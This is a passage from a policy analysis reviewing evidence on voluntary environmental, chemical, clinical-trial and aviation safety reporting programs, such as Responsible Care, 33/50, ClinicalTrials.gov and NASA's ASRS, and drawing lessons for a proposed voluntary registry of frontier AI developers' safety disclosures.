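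Members' motives for joining matter because the EPA knew which members had reported and the public did not. A member had to file a report to impress the EPA but needed only the program's logo to impress its neighbours. Delmas and Keller identified six goals that members had in joining, four of which they could achieve without reporting anything. A registry could avoid this problem by rewarding developers for filing reports rather than for joining.

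Contrary to Delmas and Keller's expectations, members that already belonged to local waste programs reported less. Delmas and Keller suggest that these organisations had learned from experience how little happens to those who don't comply. If so, experience with voluntary programs may make participants more likely to shirk.

The study also found that organisations that joined in 1999 reported less. This is weaker evidence of free riding than it appears, because they had been members for less than a year when the questionnaire arrived, and some may not yet have had a full year to report on. Members that joined between 1995 and 1998 did not differ significantly from the first entrants.

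### Early and late joiners

Climate Challenge gives better evidence on late joiners. American electric utilities and the Department of Energy set up the program in the mid-1990s, when the Clinton administration was considering tradable limits on greenhouse gases. The utilities hoped that voluntary cuts would make regulation unnecessary. Each member chose its own target for 2000 and reported its progress each year. The department reviewed the reports but imposed no penalty for missing a target, and members could leave at any time.

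In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) studied 132 utilities that produced 61 percent of US electricity. They counted a utility as an early joiner if it signed at the official ceremony in March 1995. To separate the program's effect from differences between the utilities that joined and those that didn't, they first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or never. They then used those estimates to explain its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity.

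Early joiners cut their emissions more than non-members. Late joiners did no better than non-members, and neither did members as a whole. Early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states, had closer ties to the trade association and were more visible to the public. They had already invested more in pollution control. The department had suggested that members might receive credit for their cuts if mandatory limits came later, so a utility that had begun cutting had good reason to record its efforts.

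The late joiners had a different reason to sign, which was pressure from campaigners. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because the company had not joined Climate Challenge. A company can escape this pressure by signing up and changing nothing, just as it can escape the charge for staying out in the incentive model.

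The late group was small, however. Only 18 of the program's 124 agreements came after the ceremony, although one agreement could cover several utilities. The early joiners' better results may also be partly due to investments they had made before the program began.

Another climate program, the EPA's Climate Wise, did little better. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih used confidential census data to compare its members with similar manufacturers. They estimated that the program changed members' energy spending by less than 10 percent, and probably by less than 5. They found almost no evidence that it lowered fuel bills, and electricity bills may have risen slightly at first. Their abstract appears in the EPA workshop collection *Environmental Behavior and Decision-Making*.

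### Lighter oversight as the reward

The 33/50 program, like the others, was voluntary, and nobody could enforce its targets. The EPA said that members would get no relief from normal enforcement. Innes and Sam suspected that members got it anyway, and tested this using data on 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995.

The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 accepted. These members accounted for 58.8 percent of the target chemicals released in 1990, so the program reached many of the biggest polluters. Companies were more likely to join if inspectors had visited them often. In a sample where roughly half the companies joined, a recent enforcement action raised the likelihood of joining by about 12 percentage points.

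The figures below are simple averages from Innes and Sam's sample, before any adjustment for who joined.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in target chemicals, 1988–90 (before the program) | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Cut in target chemicals, 1991–95 | 50.4% | 33.9% |
| Facilities inspected in an average year, 1989–91 | 32.3% | 25.4% |
| Facilities inspected in an average year, 1992–95 | 30.2% | 28.2% |
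| Facilities facing enforcement action in an average year, 1989–91 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Facilities facing enforcement action in an average year, 1992–95 | 7.5% | 10.6% |

Innes and Sam estimated that, after adjusting for other differences, membership had by 1995 reduced inspections by 26 to 37 percent, depending on the model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 percent. The companies that joined were the ones with the most to gain from lighter oversight.

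Whether this was a bad bargain for the public depends on what members did in return. Innes and Sam credit the program with cutting members' pollution by more than 45 percent of its 1990 level. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon put the figure below 19 percent. Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect vanishes once the analysis allows for changes that affected all companies over time. Innes and Sam also allowed for such changes, using a broader range of manufacturers, and still found a large effect, so that adjustment alone cannot explain the disagreement.

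The 45 percent figure may be too high. Innes and Sam measured releases in pounds, and members released nearly eight times as much as non-members on average in 1990. Their model adjusts for yearly changes common to all companies, but it also measures those changes in pounds. If members had only matched the non-members' 34 percent cut, their releases would still have fallen by far more pounds, and much of that drop could have shown up in the model as an effect of the program.

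The timing also raises doubts, because between 70 and 85 percent of the estimated effect came in 1992, the first full year after companies signed up. Members may have found easy cuts once they started looking, or they may have signed because cuts were already on the way. Innes and Sam reply that members had made proportionally smaller cuts than non-members before the program, so they were not simply seeking praise for past work. That answers the objection about past cuts, but the figures for 1988 to 1990 would not show projects that companies had already planned for 1992.

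Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also point to research on 33/50 in the chemical and metal industries, where members' pollution appeared to rise relative to comparable plants'. The evidence that joining 33/50 led to lighter oversight is therefore stronger than the evidence that the program reduced pollution. Companies report their own releases, so fewer inspections meant fewer chances to catch false figures.

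The EPA's later Performance Track program explicitly rewarded members with less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. The EPA closed the program in 2009. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash found that its members stood out for their eagerness to engage with officials and local communities, not for their environmental performance. Rewards for volunteering may therefore attract companies that are good at dealing with government.

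Even so, a program sometimes needs the worst performers to join. Oregon offers relief from liability and other incentives to owners who clean up contaminated land. Blackman, Lyon and Wernstedt, whose abstract is also in the EPA collection, found that Oregon's program did not mainly attract nearly clean sites whose owners wanted official confirmation that they were clean, contrary to what critics of such schemes had suspected. They also found that owners were more likely to join after the state put their land on a public list of contaminated sites. Attracting badly contaminated sites is a success if the owners then clean them up. Similarly, a safety registry would benefit if the riskiest developer joined, provided that the developer reported honestly.

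### Outside certification

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. To earn the certificate, a company sets its own goals and procedures and has an outside auditor confirm that its management system meets the standard. The standard sets no emissions limits, so a heavy polluter with orderly procedures can pass.

In a 2005 study of more than 3,000 American facilities, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than others did, even after adjustments for past emissions and for the decision to seek a certificate. This is some of the best evidence that outside audits can limit shirking without heavy penalties.

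Other research is less encouraging. Ann Terlaak, in the EPA collection, concludes that ISO 14001 certification is not a reliable sign of better environmental performance and does not substantially improve poor performers. She found that companies with several plants tended to certify their better ones, which cost less to bring up to standard. These companies earned public approval without improving their worst plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of pulp and paper mills in Quebec in which pollution from certified mills rose relative to comparable mills.

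If a registry let AI developers choose which models to submit for outside review, they could likewise submit the one with the best paperwork and leave out the one with the most worrying capabilities. A registry could prevent this by requiring members to submit every model above a set level of capability.

Responsible Care added outside certification in 2002, after industry leaders had publicly admitted that the program's results were disappointing. The change should have helped, but the evidence above cannot show whether it did, because King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001. The program's poor record is therefore evidence only against self-assessment.

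In 2008, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled the results of earlier studies of voluntary environmental programs and found no evidence that members as a group improved more than non-members. Pooling reduces the influence of any one unusual sample, but it doesn't correct studies that failed to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between members and non-members. An average across programs can also hide the results of a well-designed one.

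King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects its members' plants. The institute has twice shown its assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Its members knew a bad inspection could have consequences, even though the institute had limited powers.

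### What defenders say

Defenders of voluntary programs argue that comparing members with non-members leaves out benefits that reach both. A program might develop cleaner methods that spread through the industry, or raise the standard that the public expects of every company. Responsible Care, for example, told its members to help their suppliers and customers improve.

King and Lenox found a pattern that fits this argument. The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period they studied. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, but members improved no faster than they had before the program. If better methods were spreading, members, who attended the program's workshops, should have benefited at least as much as non-members. King and Lenox suggest instead that the program may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. That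 would still benefit the public, but it would be an odd reason to reward members. This explanation is also hard to prove, because mandatory emissions reporting and new air pollution rules affected the whole industry in the same years.

There is a little more evidence that members learned from the programs. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that Responsible Care's effect was less harmful at plants that had been polluting more, which could mean that the dirtiest plants picked up useful methods. But they estimated that the program significantly reduced pollution in only about 1 percent of the yearly records for members' plants. WasteWise members that joined partly to learn reported more than others, but this shows that keen members were more conscientious and doesn't show that the program taught them anything.

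Another objection is that researchers measured the wrong thing. The industry created Responsible Care after a deadly accident, and two of its codes dealt with process safety and emergency response, so managers may have put their effort into those areas. King and Lenox left accidents out because they are too rare to reveal much about any one company. The pollution results therefore cannot rule out that the program made plants safer.

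Members might also have measured their pollution more carefully than other companies did, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox accept that this could bias their findings about who joined. It is also a serious problem for a safety registry, because a developer that tests thoroughly and reports everything it finds may look more dangerous than one that barely tests.

### From factories to AI developers

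The pollution studies cover hundreds or thousands of companies, so one unusual member hardly affects the result. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If three of five joined a registry and disclosed more than the other two, no statistical method could show whether the registry had changed their behaviour or attracted developers that were already more open. Evaluators would have to examine each developer's filings and compare them with what it disclosed before it joined.

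Incentives also change when a group is small. Delmas and Keller draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that people shirk more easily in large groups because nobody notices when they don't contribute. WasteWise had 947 members, and a missing report from one of them had no consequences for that member, whereas a missing report from one of five frontier developers would be conspicuous. Each developer also has a large stake in the industry's reputation, as the biggest chemical companies did after Bhopal, because a disaster at one could bring public anger and strict rules on all of them.

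But a small group can just as easily agree to disclose little. King and Lenox observe that the chemical companies were protecting their shared reputation rather than the air and water, and that a trade association can do this by changing what people think instead of what its members do. The nuclear industry also had few companies, but regulation limited competition between them and a powerful regulator backed the inspections. Frontier AI developers compete hard, so each has more to lose by revealing a weakness.

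The measure of success is the hardest thing to reproduce for AI. Researchers could detect shirking in Responsible Care because every large factory, member or not, had to report its emissions by chemical and by year. AI has no equivalent figure. Each developer designs its own tests, so even the summaries that California requires are hard to compare between companies. A registry that asked members to run the same tests and report the results in the same form would help, but non-members would still have no comparable results unless the law required them.

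## What did voluntary registries in other fields collect?

The pollution programs were meant to reduce companies' pollution, and reporting mainly helped officials keep track. An AI safety registry would be meant to gather information, so the closest comparisons are the voluntary registers for greenhouse gas cuts, nanomaterials, cosmetics, clinical trials and genetically modified crops. One received 13 responses in total, while another attracted nearly every developer in its field. High participation did not guarantee that participants disclosed anything that could hurt them.

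### True reports, rising emissions

The Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry, usually called 1605(b) after a section of the Energy Policy Act of 1992, let any organisation report its emissions and what it had done to cut them. Participants got a public record of their cuts, which might count in their favour if Congress later limited emissions. A little over two hundred organisations filed in the busiest years. They included many large electric utilities but were a tiny share of the American companies that burn fuel.

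Participants could report on the whole organisation or only on projects they chose, and they certified their own figures. For example, a utility might make an old coal plant more efficient, saving a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and then open a new plant that emits three million. It could report only the first project and truthfully claim a cut of a million tonnes.

*Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reductions that companies reported to a voluntary registry with their actual emissions. It found that selective disclosure let participants report reductions while their emissions rose, and that companies that stayed out cut their emissions more than participants did. This doesn't prove that the registry increased anyone's emissions, since growing utilities with rising emissions may have had more use for a record of reductions.

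Officials could not correct for exaggeration by marking every filing down, because some companies understate their environmental performance. In *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Kim and Lyon extended the theory of corporate exaggeration to cover these companies.

Kim and Lyon could detect the selective reporting only because they had emissions figures from outside the registry. An AI developer could likewise file accurate reports about safeguards it had strengthened without revealing whether its models had become more dangerous overall, and nobody would have outside figures to check the reports against.

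The federal government later required large emitters to report their actual emissions, so a company could no longer choose which of its large plants to mention. Muller (2024) studied this program in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* and found that disclosure changed how much the plants emitted.

### Asking nicely about nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are the nearest parallel to frontier AI, because governments were trying to learn about a new technology from the companies developing it. These engineered materials have structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and at that size a familiar substance can behave differently. In the mid-2000s officials did not know which nanomaterials companies were making, or how toxic they were. In 2008 researchers at the University of Edinburgh found that certain carbon nanotubes, injected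 into the abdomens of mice, produced reactions similar to those from some asbestos fibres.

Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs ran a voluntary reporting scheme for two years from September 2006, asking companies and academic researchers for data on the physical and toxicological properties of their materials. The minister responsible, Lord Rooker, said it was critical that as many organisations as possible take part, and the chairman of the industry's trade association welcomed the scheme as "a very important step" (Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*).

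Companies largely ignored the scheme. After a year Defra had nine submissions, two from academics. An official advisory committee thought better guidance would raise participation and improve the data (Bergeson, 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). The following May the total was still nine. By then Defra was paying for a telephone survey of companies and researchers, and offering site visits to anyone who wanted help with the forms (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The final count was 13 (UK Government, 2009), compared with 37 replies to Defra's consultation on its plans for the scheme.

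The EPA began a larger program in January 2008. Manufacturers, importers, processors, users and researchers could submit what they already knew about their materials' properties, hazards, uses and handling in the basic part of the program. Companies could volunteer to produce new test data in a second part. EPA staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and promoted the program at over 30 meetings.

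Sixteen companies and trade associations had responded by the six-month deadline. Eventually, 31 companies reported on 132 materials, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. To estimate what was missing, the EPA compared the submissions with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products. Its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) concluded that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. Both lists had gaps and unverified entries, so the figure is rough, but no plausible correction would make the coverage good.

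The submissions also lacked important information. Most described a material's physical properties, its uses and the precautions that workers took, but very few included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. Many covered materials that existed only in research laboratories. The EPA identified 91 chemicals that companies probably sold in nanoscale form, but only 15 of them appeared in the program as commercial products.

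A company that submitted no toxicity data may have had none, since the basic program asked only for existing information. Dye described this problem, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding bad news or has nothing to report. The program's second part addressed it by letting companies without data volunteer to produce some, and four did. The EPA inferred that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

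### What a candid company risked

Neither scheme gave participants much in return, and in the American one a candid answer could get a company into legal trouble. A company must notify the EPA before it manufactures a chemical that is not on the federal inventory, and many companies were unsure whether a nanoscale version of a listed chemical counted as new. The EPA had warned that joining the voluntary program would not exempt companies from existing legal duties. It then found 18 materials in the submissions that might be new chemicals. Technology Law Source's *Interim report lukewarm response to EPA's nanoscale material stewardship program* (2009) said several companies should be relieved by the EPA report's disclaimer that its findings were not official policy.

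The EPA also counted it as a success that the program helped staff find several companies that needed to file notices or inquiries about their nanotubes and fullerenes (molecules of carbon shaped like cages). This helped enforcement but was unlikely to encourage companies to volunteer. In terms of the incentive model, companies had almost nothing to gain from joining and might lose a lot by being honest, so most stayed out. There was hardly any shirking in the strict sense, because the program offered so little reward.

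The EPA nevertheless considered the program a success at its halfway point. It had learned how companies handled nanomaterials and which were still in development, and the submissions covered 12 of the 14 materials that an international testing effort had chosen as representative. This is a fair defence if the aim was a first look at an unfamiliar industry. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) judged the same program by whether it could show that the materials were safe, and by that standard it failed. Officials planning an AI registry would have to decide beforehand whether they wanted a first look at the industry or evidence that its systems were safe.

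### Compulsory forms can also come back empty

Other governments concluded that reporting should not be voluntary, according to *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (Denison, 2009). In Britain, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, wanted Defra to make reporting mandatory. It also wanted a legal duty to report suspected hazards, with a degree of immunity for those who complied. The government was more hesitant, rejecting the new duty and leaning towards a simpler reporting scheme. If it began with a voluntary version and industry did not respond, it would reconsider making reporting mandatory.

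The same argument arose over food. A House of Lords committee wanted to require companies to enter their nanotechnology research in a confidential database, because voluntary schemes had failed in Britain and elsewhere (Food Manufacture's *FSA gives thumbs up to nanotechnology database* (2010)). The government replied that companies would be wary of giving commercially sensitive information "even to a Government Department", and that compulsion might push research abroad (FoodNavigator's *Nanotech disclosure may trigger R&D exodus from UK* (2010)). Opponents of compulsory AI disclosure make much the same case. The worry about confidentiality is reasonable, but it also applies to a voluntary database, where companies can withhold whatever they consider sensitive.

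In the United States, a reporting rule replaced the voluntary program in January 2017, after what Chemical Processing's *Report Your Nanoscale Materials* called a ten-year effort. The rule requires manufacturers and processors to report each nanomaterial once, with whatever health and safety information they have or can reasonably obtain, but it doesn't require them to run tests. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* estimated that the rule could affect 285 respondents a year.

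Requiring companies to report did not by itself produce many reports. The EPA had received only 90 notifications under its mandatory rule by May 2025, according to *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). Volunteers had reported 132 materials in about two years. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the mandatory rule exempts materials that lack novel properties and those that companies have already reported as new chemicals.

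Over roughly two decades, the EPA also reviewed almost 300 notices for nanomaterials that counted as new chemicals. Both duties are compulsory, but a company needs the EPA's agreement to make a new chemical. It cannot lawfully start production without filing a notice, and the EPA can attach conditions or demand tests before it agrees.

Compulsory registration also started slowly in the European Union. From 2020, EU chemicals law required companies to add information on nanoscale forms to their registrations. The European Chemicals Agency expected updates for about 300 substances, based partly on compulsory inventories in Belgium and France. ECHA (2020) reported in February that it had received updates for 36, and that half of the incoming files failed a basic check for completeness. By the end of May, the agency had updates for 54 substances, and 74 percent of files were complete, according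 to the Nanotechnology Industries Association. Even so, the agency knew roughly how many updates were missing and could reject incomplete files.

### Cosmetics: what was already on the label

From the 1970s until March 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a voluntary register of cosmetics. Companies could register their factories and file ingredient lists for products they sold to American consumers, but they received no approval in return. An industry-funded panel used the filings to identify which ingredients were common enough to review first. Because the FDA had no full list of manufacturers, it could not say exactly which ones were missing from the register.

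Filings to the register contained little new information. Companies already had to print the ingredients on the packaging of cosmetics sold in shops, so much of a typical filing repeated the label. Evidence that a product was safe, or that it had injured someone, would have been far more valuable, but the register did not obtain it.

The Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 made registration and product listing compulsory, with exemptions for some small businesses. The FDA can suspend a factory's registration if its products are likely to cause serious harm, and the factory then cannot sell cosmetics in the United States. The Act also requires companies to report serious adverse events within 15 business days and to keep records that support their products' safety, but companies do not routinely file those records.

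### The journals' ultimatum

Drug companies and researchers used to be able to run a trial and never disclose it if they disliked the result. *Issues in the Registration of Clinical Trials*, by Zarin, Ide and colleagues, points out that hiding results is an ethical problem as well as a scientific one, because patients volunteer on the understanding that the results will add to medical knowledge. If trials are listed publicly before their results are known, outsiders can see which ones have not reported any.

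Congress ordered a registry of clinical trials in 1997, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) opened ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2000. The law required registration of trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, but set no specific penalty for failing to register. Registering other trials was voluntary. From May to July 2004, the FDA found that the NIH had registered 95 percent of the trials it funded that the law covered, while drug companies had registered 66 percent of theirs (*Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*).

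Scandals over the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil then made hidden trial data a public issue. In January 2005, drug industry associations issued a joint position encouraging their members to register trials, the National Library of Medicine reported. A more effective measure came from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several leading journals. They had announced in 2004 that they would not consider a new trial for publication unless its sponsors had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register.

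ClinicalTrials.gov held nearly 13,000 studies in May 2005, more than five years after it opened (Zarin, Bergeris and colleagues, *ClinicalTrials.gov; A Report to the Board of Scientific Counselors*, 2005). Between 20 May and 11 October it grew by 73 percent, and the number of organisations supplying data nearly tripled. Universities, whose researchers need publications, produced the sharpest surge (Ganguli, *A Question of Quality*). The registry's director, Deborah Zarin, said that the "avalanche" began only with the journal editors' announcement (*National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*). The scandals and the industry's own statement in the same period may have helped, but only the editors gave researchers a September deadline.

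The change lasted. Viergever (2015) counted 3,294 newly registered trials worldwide in 2004 and 23,384 in 2013. Registrations rose fivefold relative to the number of published trials.

Many entries left out important information. A trial's primary outcome is the measure its sponsors will use to judge whether the treatment worked, and naming it in advance stops them from picking a more flattering one later. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) examined 2,670 studies that industry registered in that period. In 24 percent, the sponsors met the editors' deadline but left the primary outcome field blank, and the other entries varied widely in how specific they were.

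Registration also did not ensure that sponsors disclosed their results. A 2007 law required sponsors of many trials to post results on the registry, generally within a year of finishing, and allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41 percent of about 4,200 trials with results due, and had posted results, on time or late, for 64 percent. The government had not yet fined anyone. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Universities had rushed to register trials in 2005 because journals required it for publication, but no journal required them to post results on the registry.

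### Why crop developers turned up

Nearly every developer of a genetically modified crop sold for food in the United States has gone through a voluntary consultation with the FDA. Under a 1992 policy, the developer sends the agency a summary of its safety tests, which compare the crop with its conventional parent and look for new toxins, allergens and changes in nutrition. FDA scientists ask questions. When they have no more questions, the agency sends the developer a letter saying so and publishes it. The letter is not an approval, and the developer remains legally responsible for the food.

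Developers had good reasons to consult the FDA. The agency can remove unsafe food from the market and can treat a substance added through genetic modification as an unapproved food additive, so a developer that skipped the consultation risked a dispute with the agency after planting had begun. Grain traders and food companies mix harvests from thousands of farms and had good reason to avoid a crop without a letter. Consulting also required little extra disclosure or work. Developers generally needed permission from other American agencies to grow or sell these crops, so they could not have kept them secret. Importing countries such as Japan required safety data by law, so most of the file already existed.

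Developers kept participating even though the FDA never completed the mandatory notification rule it proposed in 2001, so fear of a coming law is unlikely to explain why they took part.

Nearly all developers took part, but it is harder to judge how candid they were. Developers choose and run the tests themselves and normally submit summaries, not raw data. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, examined a sample of consultations in 2003 and found that developers had sometimes not supplied additional data that the FDA requested. Because the process was voluntary, the agency could not compel them to and could only withhold the letter.

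### Goodwill, gatekeepers and the threat of a law

| Program | Turnout | What was missing | Main reason to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1605(b) greenhouse gas registry | Little over 200 organisations a year at its height | Increases in emissions that offset the reported cuts | Public record, hope of credit under a later law |
| UK nanomaterials scheme | 13 responses | Most of the industry | Goodwill |
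| EPA nanomaterials program | 31 companies, about 10% of materials likely on the market | Toxicity and exposure data | Goodwill |
| FDA cosmetics register | Unknown share | Injuries and evidence of safety | Goodwill, some use to the industry's own reviewers |
| Clinical trial registration, 2005 | Up 73% in under five months | Primary outcomes in a quarter of new industry entries | Publication in leading journals |
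| Genetically modified crop consultations | Nearly all developers | Raw data, some answers to follow-up questions | A letter that reduced legal and commercial risk |

The nanomaterial schemes are the clearest test of goodwill, because companies had little else to gain by taking part. There was some goodwill, since 31 companies filled in the EPA's forms and four offered to pay for tests. But most of the industry did not take part, and the companies that did left most of the questions unanswered. Frontier AI has fewer companies, so a handful of willing ones would cover a much larger share of the field. That could solve the problem of low participation, but it would not make the willing companies report their worst findings.

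Expected regulation had mixed effects. It brought companies into 1605(b), but they filed the reductions they hoped to get credit for. With nanomaterials, it may have kept companies away. The EPA said it would use the data to decide on regulation, so a company with worrying toxicity results would have been giving the agency evidence against its own product. The effect of a threatened law on candour probably depends on whether companies expect it to favour those that reported early over those that kept quiet. A vague prospect of rules gives AI developers a reason to look responsible, but not necessarily a reason to be open.

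Both programs with strong participation had a gatekeeper that controlled something participants needed. The editors controlled publication, and the FDA controlled a letter that made a crop easier to sell. But the editors required a registry entry without making sure it was complete, so a sponsor could meet a deadline with an entry that left the most important field blank. For AI, a gatekeeper would have to control something frontier developers cannot easily do without, such as large government contracts or computing power, and would have to reject incomplete filings. Medical journals would not have that leverage over a company that can publish its research on its own website.

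An AI registry could also copy the timing of clinical trial registration. Sponsors register a trial before they know the result, when disclosure takes little more than the time to fill in a form. If the trial goes badly and the sponsor withholds the result, the public entry makes the omission easy to notice. An AI registry could ask frontier developers to list each dangerous-capability test, and the result that would worry them, before they run it. A developer could still withhold the outcome, as the sponsors of more than a third of the trials in the *Lancet* study did, but the public could see that it had planned the test.

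## Which rewards have bought candid disclosure in other fields?

Companies that left toxicity data off their nanomaterial forms had little to gain from sharing bad news and possibly something to lose. A government can reduce that risk by promising not to punish people for what they report. American agencies have made versions of this promise to pilots and polluters, and Congress has protected companies that share information about cyberattacks. Another program offers fewer inspections to workplaces that report few injuries.

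### Immunity for pilots

In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain earlier, and that airline had warned its own pilots but not its competitors', according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can suspend them, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA. NASA receives the reports and has no power over anyone's licence.

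Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators can confidentially report anything unsafe to NASA, including their own mistakes. The FAA cannot use the report against them. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation but waives the fine or suspension.

NASA (2021) sets out the waiver's limits. The pilot must send the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. Deliberate violations and incidents that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify. Crimes and accidents are excluded altogether. Under the FAA's *Business Rules*, reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Department of Justice, and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

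Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the FAA will notice. If a suspension would cost $20,000 in lost pay, the waiver is worth $1,000 on average. The pilot gets it by filing a report that nobody can use against them. The waiver covers only the incident described in the report, so a blank form would earn the pilot nothing. The pilots' association AOPA notes in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file to get the waiver.

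NASA has collected more than 2 million reports since 1976, according to its page *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, far more than any other program in this comparison. Fewer than 20 percent of them enter the system's database. The number of reports doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented, and in 2004 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program to evaluate the system's effectiveness. The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because people who have committed a violation have an extra reason to file. Because the waiver excludes deliberate violations, a pilot who broke a rule on purpose has a reason to describe it as a slip.

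### Smaller fines for polluters

Companies that look for their own violations can create evidence against themselves. The brewer Coors audited its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) presents Coors as a company that suffered for its honesty. *Competing Visions* (Rechtschaffen, 2000) reports that Colorado officials disputed this and said the violations had come to light through a government-ordered inventory. It adds that agencies very rarely used companies' audits against them. The story still helped companies lobby for protection, and by 2000 twenty-four states had laws that kept audits confidential or gave companies immunity for violations they found and reported.

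The EPA thought such laws went too far, and in 1995 it adopted a narrower alternative, the Audit Policy. An EPA fine has two parts: one recovers the money a company saved by breaking the law, and the other, the "gravity" part, punishes the violation. A company pays none of the gravity part if it finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days, and corrects it, usually within 60 days. If it meets the other conditions but found the violation without systematic audits, it pays a quarter of the gravity part. The EPA also gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for prosecution.

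The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations found through legally required monitoring. The company also has to pay back what it saved by not complying, unless the amount is insignificant. Pfaff and colleagues explain that if companies could keep these savings, they would have an incentive to put off repairs and confess just before the EPA caught them.

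By October 1999, about 670 organisations had taken the offer and disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The National Law Review has since reported totals of more than 10,000 organisations and nearly 28,000 facilities.

The violations that companies disclosed were mostly minor. Pfaff and colleagues compared disclosures from 1994 to 1999 with the violations in the EPA's ordinary cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations but only 17 percent of the ordinary ones. In one batch of 600 disclosed violations that the EPA publicised, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The average fine for a disclosed violation, before any discount, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's administrative cases and far more in the cases it took to federal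 court.

One explanation from Pfaff and colleagues is based on how the fine is split. Let F be the total fine, x the share of it that is gravity, and p the chance that the EPA finds the violation on its own. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), and a company that keeps quiet pays pF on average. Reporting is cheaper only if x is greater than 1 − p.

Suppose a company that stays silent has a 20 percent chance of being caught and fined $100,000, so it pays $20,000 on average. If it reports, the gravity part of the fine is waived. A company that forgot to file a form saved almost nothing, so gravity might be 90 percent of the fine. It would pay $10,000 if it reported, so it is better off reporting. A company that avoided buying an expensive filter saved a lot, so gravity might be only 40 percent. It would pay $60,000 if it reported, so it is better off staying silent. Doubling the fines would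 change neither decision, because each company would pay twice as much whether or not it reported. Raising the chance of detection above 60 percent would make the second company report too. Pfaff and colleagues could not test this explanation, because the EPA's data did not separate the two parts of the fine.

### Did the polluters that confessed improve?

A company could admit to missing paperwork to look cooperative while it continues to pollute. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested for this by matching facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had identical recent records of inspections, violations and enforcement. Their sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed violations. They tracked how often regulators inspected each facility under the Clean Air Act. Where the data allowed, they also counted toxic releases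 outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank.

The table shows how disclosing facilities changed relative to matched facilities that had not disclosed. A "clean" record means no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before it.

| Disclosing facilities | Abnormal toxic releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | Down 20% | Down 17% |
| Clean record | Down 23% | Down 23% |
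| Poor record | No significant change | No significant change |

Regulators eased scrutiny of facilities with clean records, a reward the policy had never promised, and those facilities' releases seem to have improved. Neither change occurred at facilities with poor records. A former EPA lawyer told one of the researchers that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag", so a company could not count on goodwill.

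These results are better than most from the voluntary pollution programs, but they have some of the same weaknesses. Facilities report their own abnormal releases. A company that was already tightening its procedures might also have been more likely to disclose, and matching on past records can't rule that out. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) again concluded that disclosers improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that the lighter enforcement was warranted.

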